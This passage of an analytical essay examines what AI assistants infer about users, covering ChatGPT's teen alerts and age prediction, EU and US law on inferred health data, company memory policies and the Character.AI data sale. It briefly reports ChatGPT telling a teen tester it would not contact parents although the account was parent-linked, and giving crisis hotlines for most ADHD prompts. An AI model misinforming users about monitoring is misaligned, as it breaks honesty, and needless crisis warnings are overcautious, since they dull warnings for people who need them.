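For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts. Posing as teenagers, they talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. During weeks of other tests, the group received four alerts, two before OpenAI launched ChatGPT's teen version in August and two after. One of the two earlier alerts arrived three days after the first disclosure of a crisis.

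Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. This is possible, but four alerts are weak evidence for it. OpenAI also told the group that alerts only work once accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. The new accounts were also free, while those that produced alerts were paid. The accounts that had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts are more informative, though the group doesn't say how many there were.

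The Centre for Countering Digital Hate also had mixed results. Its four parent accounts received two alerts in Ireland, one in the UK, and none in the United States or Canada. All three concerned suicide and self-harm, although the researchers had also tested eating disorders and drugs.

### Age prediction

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses how long an account has existed, what times of day the person uses it, how they use it, and the age they gave. By November, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics of the person's conversations. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI gives the account the more protective treatment.

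An account judged to belong to someone under 18 stays open, but ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August, OpenAI has placed these accounts in the teen version described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version also encourages users to work through their homework instead of copying an answer, and reminds them to take breaks.

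An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once a person has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. To stop the guessing, a person must therefore provide better evidence of their age than the guess was based on, much as the simulated users had to reveal the truth to correct an assistant's mistake. Verification isn't available to every account, but people whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can use it at any time.

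OpenAI has not published how many adults it wrongly places in ChatGPT's teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck there, but the error rate can't be calculated from complaints. If nine in ten of ChatGPT's billion weekly users are adults, misclassifying even 1% of them would put 9 million adults in the teen version.

The system also made the opposite mistake, at one point classifying under-18s as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Common Sense Media's results look worse. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen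 version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Perhaps a week was too short for a model that relies on patterns of use over time.

But ChatGPT had correctly acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13. The separate system that applies the protections did not act on that information. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found something similar in tests of five popular assistants, including ChatGPT, in the winter of 2025–26. The researchers wrote as children and asked each assistant to guess their age. When they stated an age or school year, the guesses were 93% to 99% accurate. When they gave only hints, such as a sum or a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the chat went on. Yet no assistant blocked a user it had recognised as under 13, although all five companies' policies barred such children or required a parent's consent.

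### The argument from a duty to protect

*Reaching the last mile?* (2026) examines chatbots that give patients health questionnaires in the European Union, where most countries recognise a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Earlier questionnaires had no way to respond when a patient reported suicidal thoughts, so nobody blamed them for not doing so. Because a chatbot can respond, people may come to expect it to.

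OpenAI knows that many of its users talk about suicide. The case for having ChatGPT infer who is in danger, and not just respond to each message as it comes, rests on three premises:

1. Some danger shows only when software considers several messages together.
2. The harm is grave and cannot be undone.
3. The response is mild, so a mistake costs little.

The age tests support the idea that hints add up, since the assistants' guesses more than doubled in accuracy as the chat went on. But a hospice nurse or a crisis line volunteer could produce months of conversations about death for innocent reasons. The studies of search histories are also discouraging, since nearly all alarms about the general public would be false. Writing a safety summary is easier, because it can record what people said without predicting what they will do.

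A more awkward objection is that ChatGPT still misses danger that is visible in a single message. Psychiatrists advising Common Sense Media identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. ChatGPT provided one for 77% of them before the teen version launched and 74% afterwards. For the prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The underlying model may have changed between the two tests, so the teen version may not have caused the declines. Improving these replies would require no history. The summaries can still be useful, but they are not the only way to meet the duty, and perhaps not the best place to start.

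The gravity of the harm matters because it lowers the probability at which acting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in danger, *B* the benefit of responding if they are, and *C* the cost of responding if they are not. Responding is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If helping one person in danger is worth 99 needless interventions, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify intervening. *B* is the value of what the response achieves, not the value of a life, and it may be small if people ignore the response, as nearly everyone interviewed about Google's hotline link had done. If a response helps only 1 in 20 of the people in danger who receive it, *B* is a twentieth as large and the threshold rises from 1% to about 17%. OpenAI's tests measure whether ChatGPT gave the intended response, not whether it made anyone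 safer, so they leave *B* unknown.

The seriousness of a risk is also not enough to justify looking for signs of it, because a company could use the same reasoning to look for signs of cancer, domestic violence or terrorism. OpenAI has already said that it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks. It would then be inferring that the user is dangerous, which the user would have much less reason to welcome.

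Some of OpenAI's responses are milder than others. A gentler reply or a hotline number may only briefly irritate a healthy person, but repetition can make it more harmful. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A teenager who sees hotline numbers whenever she asks about concentrating may no longer notice them when she needs one.

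Telling another person is a bigger step. One invented teenager in the tests, aged 14, lived with an abusive father. In another message, a tester wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Alerting that father could put the teenager in more danger than anything else OpenAI does. *Reaching the last mile?* raises a different objection to alerting clinicians automatically. Competent adults may refuse treatment even at serious risk, and an automatic alert takes away their choice of whether to seek help. This objection largely doesn't apply to Trusted Contact, because adults sign up for it themselves. It applies partly to safety summaries, which don't alert anyone else but which users can't decline.

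The same reasoning applies to age prediction. The harm it guards against is usually less grave than suicide, but mistakes are easier to correct, because an adult misjudged as a minor can prove their age with an ID, while someone wrongly judged suicidal has no equivalent proof.

### People who stop asking

The argument also depends on people continuing to talk to ChatGPT as they did before. But a man who has told nobody about his suicidal thoughts may keep them from ChatGPT too if he expects it to record them, and others may move to an assistant with fewer safeguards. Nobody appears to have measured how many people react to safety monitoring in these ways.

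If the benefit is small, it would not take many people leaving to cancel it. Suppose the extra inference helps 1 in 50 of the people in danger who keep talking, while 1 in 5 of those who stop come to harm that a conversation would have prevented. The inference then does more harm than good if more than about 9% of the people in danger stop. If it helped 1 in 10 instead, it would do more harm than good only if more than a third stopped. These numbers are also invented.

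*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), which studied people who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health, gives some reason to think that few would leave. Most participants had never changed their default privacy settings, even where changing them could have eased their concerns. People who don't look at the settings probably haven't heard of safety summaries and so wouldn't leave because of them.

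But a safeguard that depends on people not noticing it may stop working once they do. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT assured one tester that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's. A teenager who believed that and then learned her mother had been alerted would have good reason never to confide in ChatGPT again, and would probably tell her friends.

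## How the law treats inferred health, religion and sexuality

OpenAI wrote its own rules for safety summaries and age prediction, but the European Union and several American states restrict what companies may do with guesses about a person's health, and in some cases about religion or sexuality. Lawmakers mostly had advertisers, shops and employers in mind, so it is not always clear how these laws apply to an assistant's memory.

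### Special categories of data

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR protects special categories of personal data, which include health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and ethnic origin. A company may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the one most likely to fit an assistant is the user's explicit consent. A company can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", weighed against those of the person, but Article 9 has no such exception.

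The GDPR defines processing to include collecting, storing, using and disclosing data. If Article 9 covers an inference about someone's health, its ban on processing therefore applies to drawing the inference as well as to using, stating, keeping or sharing it.

The text of Article 9 is less clear about whether it covers inferences. It refers to data "revealing" religion or politics but "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could mean only direct information, such as a diagnosis. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has considered indirect evidence in three cases.

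### A partner's name, a website visit and a pharmacy order

In Lithuania, people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes one person who was sanctioned for failing to file a declaration and went to court.

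Readers can usually deduce a declarant's sexual orientation from the declarant's name and their partner's. For this reason, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that publishing a partner's name amounts to processing sensitive data. The court could have read the law more narrowly, since Max, Alex and Pat are in themselves just names, as Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out. But according to the law firm Wiggin, the judges thought a narrow reading would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others.

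The second case, *Case C-252/21 Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, concerned Facebook's collection of data about what its users did on other websites and apps. These included gay dating sites, political parties' sites and health sites, according to IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that collecting data about such visits and linking it to a user's account counts as processing sensitive data if doing so can reveal a protected trait.

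That ruling applies whether the trait belongs to the user or to somebody else, according to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, from the EU's fundamental-rights agency. Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* notes that the ruling also applies whatever the company's purpose and whether or not the information is accurate. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

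The ruling is much vaguer about when a visit reveals anything. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticizes the judges for suggesting that merely opening a page could be enough but leaving the German court to decide when. The criticism is fair, because a person who opens a page about HIV may be a patient, a nurse or a student.

In the third case, a German pharmacist sued another who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, where customers entered their names, addresses and details of what they wanted, as *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* describes. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, did not think these orders were health data. But in October 2024 the judges decided that they were, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

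This was true even if the medicines were for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty", as quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, a link between the product, its medical use and an identifiable person is enough. Someone who orders hay fever tablets for a flatmate has therefore also given the pharmacy health data.

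The judges also ruled that EU countries may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches. Where national law permits it, a rival company could bring a case about an assistant's memory without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Applying the cases to an assistant's memory

None of the three cases involved an AI assistant, but some of their implications for one seem fairly clear. Suppose an assistant had read Thelma Arnold's searches and saved the note "User has bipolar disorder". The note names a health condition and is about an identifiable customer. Under the pharmacy ruling, Article 9 would apply even if the company was only guessing, and under the Meta ruling it would apply even if the guess was wrong.

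The note that ChatGPT might save about a user's pregnant wife Maria falls under Article 9 as well. Her husband can consent to the storage of his own health data but not hers. Assistants have no obvious way to ask people like Maria for consent, so it is hard to see which exception would apply.

For the user's own data, the company would need explicit consent or another exception. A memory setting that was already on when the person opened the account would be weak evidence of explicit consent. Claude's default is easier to defend because it leaves out health and religion until the user chooses to include them. A safety summary about suicide is harder to defend. Article 9 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a suicidal adult who is typing messages can usually consent. So OpenAI might have to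 rely on a national law that permits such processing in the public interest.

It is less clear whether Article 9 applies before the assistant has written down an inference. Somebody might ask about soft cheese, ibuprofen and a refund on a scuba course, which together suggest pregnancy. If data falls under Article 9 whenever software could deduce a protected trait from it, most long chat histories are sensitive from the start, and the rule for sensitive and ordinary data collected together would then cover the recipes and spreadsheets in them too. But soft cheese, unlike hay fever tablets, has no stated medical use, so a question about it may not count as health data.

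The judges also gave no figure for "a certain degree of probability". In the earlier examples, evidence with the same likelihood ratio gave an 83% chance of pregnancy and a 4.8% chance of a rare illness. A court would probably decide that 83% is high enough. If it decided that 4.8% is not, Article 9 would not apply to a company that stored the illness as a 4.8% probability, but would apply if the company recorded the same guess as a fact.

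Legal writers disagree about whether the broad reading is good. Verfassungsblog (2025) acknowledges that Article 9 is hard to apply in practice because, with AI, almost anything can become relevant to a sensitive trait. CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that reading the categories too broadly makes companies spend money on compliance when it would do more good elsewhere. The argument has some merit, since a company that must treat a lasagne recipe as health data may ask for consent to everything and teach users to click without reading. Applying Article 9 only when a company draws or saves a conclusion about health would avoid much of the problem, but the judges have not limited it this way.

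Even when the company has consent, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to suggest a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. An assistant that infers too much might wrongly conclude that the user is no longer allergic.

In 2025 the Italian data-protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for having no legal basis for using people's data, a poor privacy notice and no age checks. Because the fine rested on those grounds, the case is little help in working out how the law treats inferences.

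### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission nearly proposed removing most of this protection. In November 2025, a draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, leaked. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the draft would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveal a trait. Information deduced by profiling or by combining records would no longer have automatically qualified.

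The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave an example of what that would allow. A courier company tracks its employees' work phones, notices that one keeps visiting a clinic at lunchtime and infers that she is ill. The inference would lose its special protection, and the employer could keep it on record for decisions about promotion. The institute also mentioned shopping habits that suggest a pregnancy, as in the Target story.

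The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the EU's board of data-protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). But the published version contained new exceptions to Article 9 (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). One would let sensitive data remain in AI systems where removing it would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken protection for both stated and inferred traits.

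Member states have since proposed narrowing the exception. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would limit it to sensitive data that is "incidental and residual". The company must not have intended to process such data, must have tried to avoid it and must erase any it finds. If erasing the data would mean rebuilding the model, the company must at least keep it from shaping the model's outputs or reaching other people. The exception would also not cover data that people provide to an AI system while using it.

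A user's messages clearly fall outside that exception. An inference drawn from them is a little different, because the user never provided it. But a company that designs software to write notes about its users could hardly describe a note about their health as an accidental leftover. As drafted, the exception would do little for a company whose assistant saved a guess that a user has cancer, although it would help one whose training data contained somebody's old blog post about cancer.

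The member states agreed on a final position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the limit to incidental data and the duty to delete. It also includes a new article on AI and legitimate interests, which is more disputed. The privacy group noyb claims in *AI* (2026) that the article would let companies use almost any personal data without consent as long as AI was involved. Cornelißen reads it as confirming what many companies already do and keeping their duty to weigh their interests against the individual's, and the June draft supports this reading.

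Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban in Article 9. The new article would matter more for guesses about someone's age, income or loneliness than for guesses about illness, religion or sexuality.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the member states. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse excessive requests from people for their own data, which worries researchers who depend on such requests.

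### Three American states

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't reach a person's private chats with an assistant. Some states have filled part of the gap, in quite different ways:

| | Drawing and using | Keeping | Passing on |
|---|---|---|---|
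| Washington (health only) | Needs consent, unless necessary for something the person asked for | Same rule, and the person can demand deletion | Needs separate consent, or a signed authorisation for a sale |
| Colorado (health, religion, sexuality and some others) | Needs consent, unless the purpose is obvious | 24 hours at most without consent | Needs consent |
| California (any trait) | No consent needed, but people can limit some uses of sensitive data | Allowed, but the company must show the person on request | People can opt out of sale and of sharing for advertising |

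Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, defines health data to include health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health, and explicitly covers inference by algorithms or machine learning. The Act also defines "collect" to include "infer", so a company that works out that a user is pregnant has collected health data even if it saves nothing. People can sue under the state's consumer-protection law without waiting for the attorney general to act.

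The attorney general's guidance on the act uses the Target story as an example. A pregnancy score based on someone's purchases is health data, but the purchase records are not unless the company processes them to link the person to a health condition. The guidance is clearer than European law about the six questions. They are ordinary data while they are only stored in the log, and they become health data when software uses them to infer that the user is pregnant.

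The exception for things the person asked for is still open to interpretation. If a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen, inferring that she may be pregnant arguably helps the assistant answer her. Storing that inference in case she asks next month which cheeses she can eat is harder to justify without her consent.

Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, deal with what they call sensitive data inferences. They give the example of location data. A person's movements may not be sensitive in themselves, but using them to infer that he visited a mosque, and from that his religion, is. Without consent, a company may process such an inference only about somebody over 13 and only if four conditions hold:

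1. The purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person in that context.
2. The company permanently deletes the inference, and the personal data, within 24 hours of finishing.
3. It does not share either with anyone, including contractors and affiliated companies.
4. It uses them for no purpose other than the one it disclosed.

These conditions allow an assistant to draw an inference, use it for one answer and forget it. They rule out persistent memory, because a note deleted within 24 hours can't be used in a conversation the following week. The second condition may be even stricter, since the personal data to be deleted seems to include the chat that led to the inference. The third would exclude many small companies whose assistants run on another company's model.

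California instead relies mainly on letting people see what a company has inferred about them. Its Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences used to create a profile as personal information. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that a person who asks for their data is entitled to these inferences too, including those the company generated internally or based on public records. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm behind the inferences, but it can't withhold the inferences themselves just by calling them trade secrets.

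An inference that doesn't go into a profile is exempt. Bonta's example was a company that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel. An assistant's memory looks much more like a profile than like that single-use inference, so a Californian should be able to obtain guesses that the assistant has stored but its memory page leaves out.

A person who can see an inference may not be able to have it deleted. The act's right to deletion covers information that a company collected *from* the person, and a company could argue that it produced the inference itself. The right to correct mistakes is harder for a company to avoid.

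In July 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged, among other things, that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles written for people newly diagnosed with particular diseases. The state treated the titles as suggesting a diagnosis, even though some readers must have been relatives.

### Laws written for chatbots

A 2025 Utah law bars the makers of mental-health chatbots from selling users' messages or identifiable health information, or sharing them with third parties except in a few cases. It also bars them from using the messages to choose advertisements for other products. It does not stop the chatbots from drawing conclusions about users and keeping them. The law applies only to chatbots that present themselves as a kind of therapist or that a reasonable person would take for one, so it may not cover the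 general assistants that most people use. Since January 2025, California's privacy act has explicitly covered personal information in AI systems that can output it.

Other laws require chatbot makers to look for signs of illness. Since November 2025, New York has required makers of AI companions to take reasonable steps to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts that users express. Since January 2026, California has required makers of companion chatbots to have a plan for suicidal users, and from July 2027 it will also require them to report how often they refer people to crisis services.

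The New York wording covers what a user *expresses*, so it can be read as requiring a company to respond to a plain statement but not to search months of chats for hints. If a company does search, infers that a user in Seattle is suicidal and keeps a note, that note is health data under Washington's act. The company would have to get consent or argue that the assessment is a necessary part of the service, though few people ask an assistant to assess their suicide risk.

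### A right to reasonable inferences

Apart from the general duties of accuracy and fairness, most of these rules depend on what an inference is about and whether the person agreed to it, and much less on whether the inference is sound. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, proposed changing that in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019).

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" argues that the GDPR treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, which people can do little to see, correct or challenge. Part of its evidence comes from two older Court of Justice cases. In 2014 the court held that the Dutch immigration service's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were personal data, but that candidates could not use the right of correction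 to improve wrong answers. Under this approach, people can correct the facts that went into a judgement about them but have little say over the judgement.

The new right would apply to high-risk inferences. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
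2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that failed these tests.

In the case of the inferred pregnancy, questions about food and medicine seem an acceptable basis for a warning about ibuprofen, and even a fairly uncertain guess is enough, because a mistaken warning does almost no harm. Selling the same guess to a pram maker would probably fail the second test, however accurate it was. A system that told Bing users they might have pancreatic cancer would fail the third, because the researchers had no confirmed diagnoses to check it against.

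Later rulings have addressed some of Wachter and Mittelstadt's concerns. Since the three cases on indirect evidence, a European company has needed an exception under Article 9 to infer someone's religion or illness. Their proposal would add protection for traits that Article 9 doesn't cover, such as income or fearfulness. It would also protect users who have consented, since people who click "agree" can't know how often the guesses are wrong.

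The main difficulty is that the first two tests depend on the word "acceptable", and people disagree about what it covers. A parent may think it acceptable for ChatGPT to infer from late-night chats that a teenager is depressed, and the teenager may disagree. Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave much of this to lawmakers and regulators, sector by sector. That is sensible, but the right would have little content until they had decided. Until then, companies would write the first justifications themselves, and most could find a reason why an inference they wanted to draw was relevant.

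The third test is more precise, but to show that its guesses about religion are reliable, a company needs to know the actual religion of many users. It would have to ask them for the kind of information that Article 9 is meant to protect, or test the method on volunteers who may not resemble its other users.

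## Which inferences an assistant should refuse to draw, use or keep

In most of the cases so far, people typed something for one purpose and somebody else drew a conclusion from it for a different one. They usually didn't know about the conclusion, so they couldn't dispute it. But the cases differ in ways that affect what an assistant should do.

Some differences come from the trait itself. Software can detect a pregnancy in someone's life quite reliably, but almost every suicide alarm it raised about the general public would be false. Someone may keep a religion for life but be in a suicidal crisis for only a day. Other differences depend on how the inference is used. If an assistant guesses that a woman is pregnant, it can help her by warning her about ibuprofen. The same guess helps a shop that wants to sell her nappies, and may harm her if her father sees the shop's coupons. A list of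 forbidden traits can take account of error rates and how long a fact stays true, but not of who benefits or who finds out. Even so, the big companies rely mostly on such lists.

### What Google, Anthropic and Meta allow

In January 2026 Google began letting some American subscribers connect its assistant, Gemini, to their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced that Gemini tries to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss such data if the user asks. A longer paper from Google, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), lists the mistakes the company was still trying to fix. Google's examples are harmless, but each has a sensitive counterpart:

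| Google's example | The same mistake with a sensitive trait |
|---|---|
| Someone buys concert tickets for a brother, and Gemini thinks the buyer likes heavy metal | Someone looks up bipolar disorder for a friend, and the assistant thinks the searcher has it |
| Someone returns a book, and Gemini recommends the sequel | Someone miscarries, and the assistant recommends prams |
| Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left | The assistant mentions the new address of a woman who has fled her husband, on a tablet he can still read |
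| Someone says they don't usually eat steak, and Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week later | Someone says they are not depressed, and the assistant goes on treating them as if they were |

Google's rule is supposed to prevent the mistakes in the right-hand column, but it relies on the same model to detect that an assumption is sensitive. The rule also doesn't specify what Gemini may assume once a user has asked a health question. Woodward gives the example of a parent whose many photos of a golf course lead Gemini to infer that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. He can correct this by saying he doesn't like golf. But people can't always correct a sensitive guess without revealing the truth, and Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections.

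Anthropic's rules cover what Claude keeps. Users can choose to let Claude remember sensitive topics, and Anthropic suggests using this setting for things like a gluten allergy that matters for recipes. Users see a notice each time Claude saves a sensitive topic, and turning the setting off removes those notes. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude never saves some things, even at the user's request, including criminal history, immigration status, and government ID and financial account numbers. These rules don't stop Claude from guessing that someone is pregnant and using the guess in the same conversation.

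Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, so a chat about hiking might lead to advertisements for boots. Tech.co's *Meta Will Start Using Your AI Chats to Target Ads at You* reports that users cannot opt out. Meta promises not to use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose advertisements, but it doesn't make the same promise about recommended posts.

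According to Meta's help page, Meta AI also saves details about users without being asked, although "certain topics", which the page doesn't name, may require an explicit request. Sherwood News reported that when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Meta's new AI app, he found sensitive topics in its memory that Meta had said it would try to leave out. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, points out that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user. Meta could therefore learn about a woman's cancer from her brother, even if she has never mentioned it to Meta herself.

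Google mainly restricts drawing an inference, Anthropic restricts keeping it, and Meta restricts one way of using it. All three define their limits by subject, so it is unclear how the limits apply to the six questions that suggest a pregnancy. A filter that checks one message at a time might let all six through, and software could later combine them into a conclusion about health.

### How 18 people reacted to inferences about themselves

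Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, draws conclusions about the person and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated 215 of these conclusions. Each user picked six, and the tool chose as many as six more that it scored as especially sensitive.

The 18 participants were more curious than distressed. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one compared the tool to a journal, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Conclusions that they found intrusive got an average comfort score of 3.2 when they had expected them and 1.7 when they were surprised. One woman, shown a conclusion about the strain of studying while caring for someone, said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI."

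The participants rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate. Of the conclusions that made them uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. In one inaccurate case, the tool mistook a detail in a job description that a participant had pasted in for a fact about the participant. Better software could have prevented at most the 22 inaccurate conclusions. It would not have prevented the 15 accurate ones, which included one about legal records and gender identity, and it might have produced more like them.

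People's comfort varied most with who would receive the conclusion. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside software used it to act on the person's behalf. People were also more protective of conclusions about their relationships than of those about their interests. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, though, so the study can't show whether people objected to advertisers themselves or to advertising.

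These averages probably overstate how comfortable people are with such conclusions. The participants were mostly young and used to AI, and all had agreed to upload their whole chat history to a stranger's software. They also had nothing at stake, since no insurer or parent would see the conclusions. The ranking of recipients is more convincing than the averages, because the same people rated the same conclusions for each recipient.

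### Five rules and where they fail

The simplest rule bans inferences about listed traits, such as health or religion. Users can understand a list, and an outsider can test whether a company follows it. But Monteiro and colleagues found that opinions varied so much within each category that they think blanket bans would forbid too much. An assistant that ignores everything about a person's health will also sometimes give dangerous advice. Lists also forbid too little, since neither Meta's list nor the GDPR's special categories mention debt or a violent husband.

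Contextual integrity leads to a more flexible rule, which is to follow the norms of the setting in which the person was speaking. In line with this rule, 12 of the 18 participants objected to conclusions that crossed from one part of life into another, such as a remark about family turning up in an account used for work. But companies can change the norms. Meta defended its advertising policy partly by writing, "Many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant." If people come to expect a practice because companies keep doing it, their expectation is a poor reason to approve of it. A defender of the rule could reply that we should judge a new practice by the purpose of the setting, as we would if hospitals started selling patient lists, but a general assistant has no single purpose.

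Monteiro and colleagues favour showing users each inference with the evidence for it, so that they can reject, correct or restrict it, or let it expire. They argue that this would improve both privacy and usefulness, because the inferences that bothered people were often poor guides to what they wanted. That seems right for tastes and habits, but it works less well when the user doesn't know the answer either. Someone shown "possible early Parkinson's disease" can't correct it without a medical assessment, and is likely to be frightened. Displaying an inference can also reveal it to anyone else who sees the screen.

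Another rule would permit only inferences that are reliable and relevant, much as Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed for European law. It would rule out most of the guesses about cancer and suicide. But requiring reliability doesn't protect people who would be harmed by a correct inference. In a country that imprisons gay people, software that correctly identified gay users would be far more dangerous than software that guessed at random, and only the relevance requirement would protect them.

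Finally, a rule that permits whatever protects life would be too broad. Almost any conversation might matter in a later emergency, so the rule would justify keeping everything about everybody. It also doesn't help when the danger comes from someone who would receive the warning.

I think none of these rules can govern all five acts, but several of them suit one act well.

Reliability and relevance are sensible tests for whether an assistant should draw or use an inference. Whether it should pass one on depends mostly on the norms of the setting. Lists of categories work best for deciding what to keep, because too much caution there only means that users have to repeat some things. Showing users their notes is a useful check on what the assistant does keep. Danger to life can justify exceptions, as long as each has a time limit.

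### Whether an unused guess can wrong someone

Some philosophers think a guess can wrong a person even if it changes nothing and nobody reads it. Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong somebody even if the believer has evidence for it and never acts on it. Suppose a guest at a club takes a black man for a waiter because most of the black men there are waiters. The man may reasonably resent her assumption, even if she never asks him for a drink.

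Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that people who make some information public can keep a right to privacy over other facts they didn't intend it to reveal. If that is true of public posts, it should be at least as true of questions typed to one company.

One objection is that people draw conclusions about each other all the time. A shopkeeper who notices a customer's limp has inferred something about his health, and it would be odd to say that she has violated his rights. It is also unclear how far either argument applies to software. Basu's argument is about what people owe one another, and a program that calculates a score and deletes it may not believe anything. Rumbold and Wilson's doesn't depend on belief, but it seems to apply only if somebody learns what was inferred.

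The case that a model wrongs someone by making a passing guess and discarding it is therefore weak. A ban on such guesses would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because models seem to form internal representations of their users as they answer. The case is much stronger when a company sets out to discover something about its users with no purpose yet in mind, for instance by running software over every account to find the gay users. The company can easily refrain from doing that, and if it goes ahead, it will have a file that someone may use later.

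### What happens to saved inferences when a company fails

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went bankrupt in the autumn of 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The proposed sale included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or eating disorders. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data also included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Those scores are inferences, and the users presumably never expected a buyer to see them.

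Character.AI's privacy policy had said, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reported that a Justice Department office called the policy ambiguous and quoted the chatbot promising to share nothing "unless you give the okay". According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the first proposed terms would have ended the company's privacy promises when the sale closed and let the buyer ignore requests to delete data.

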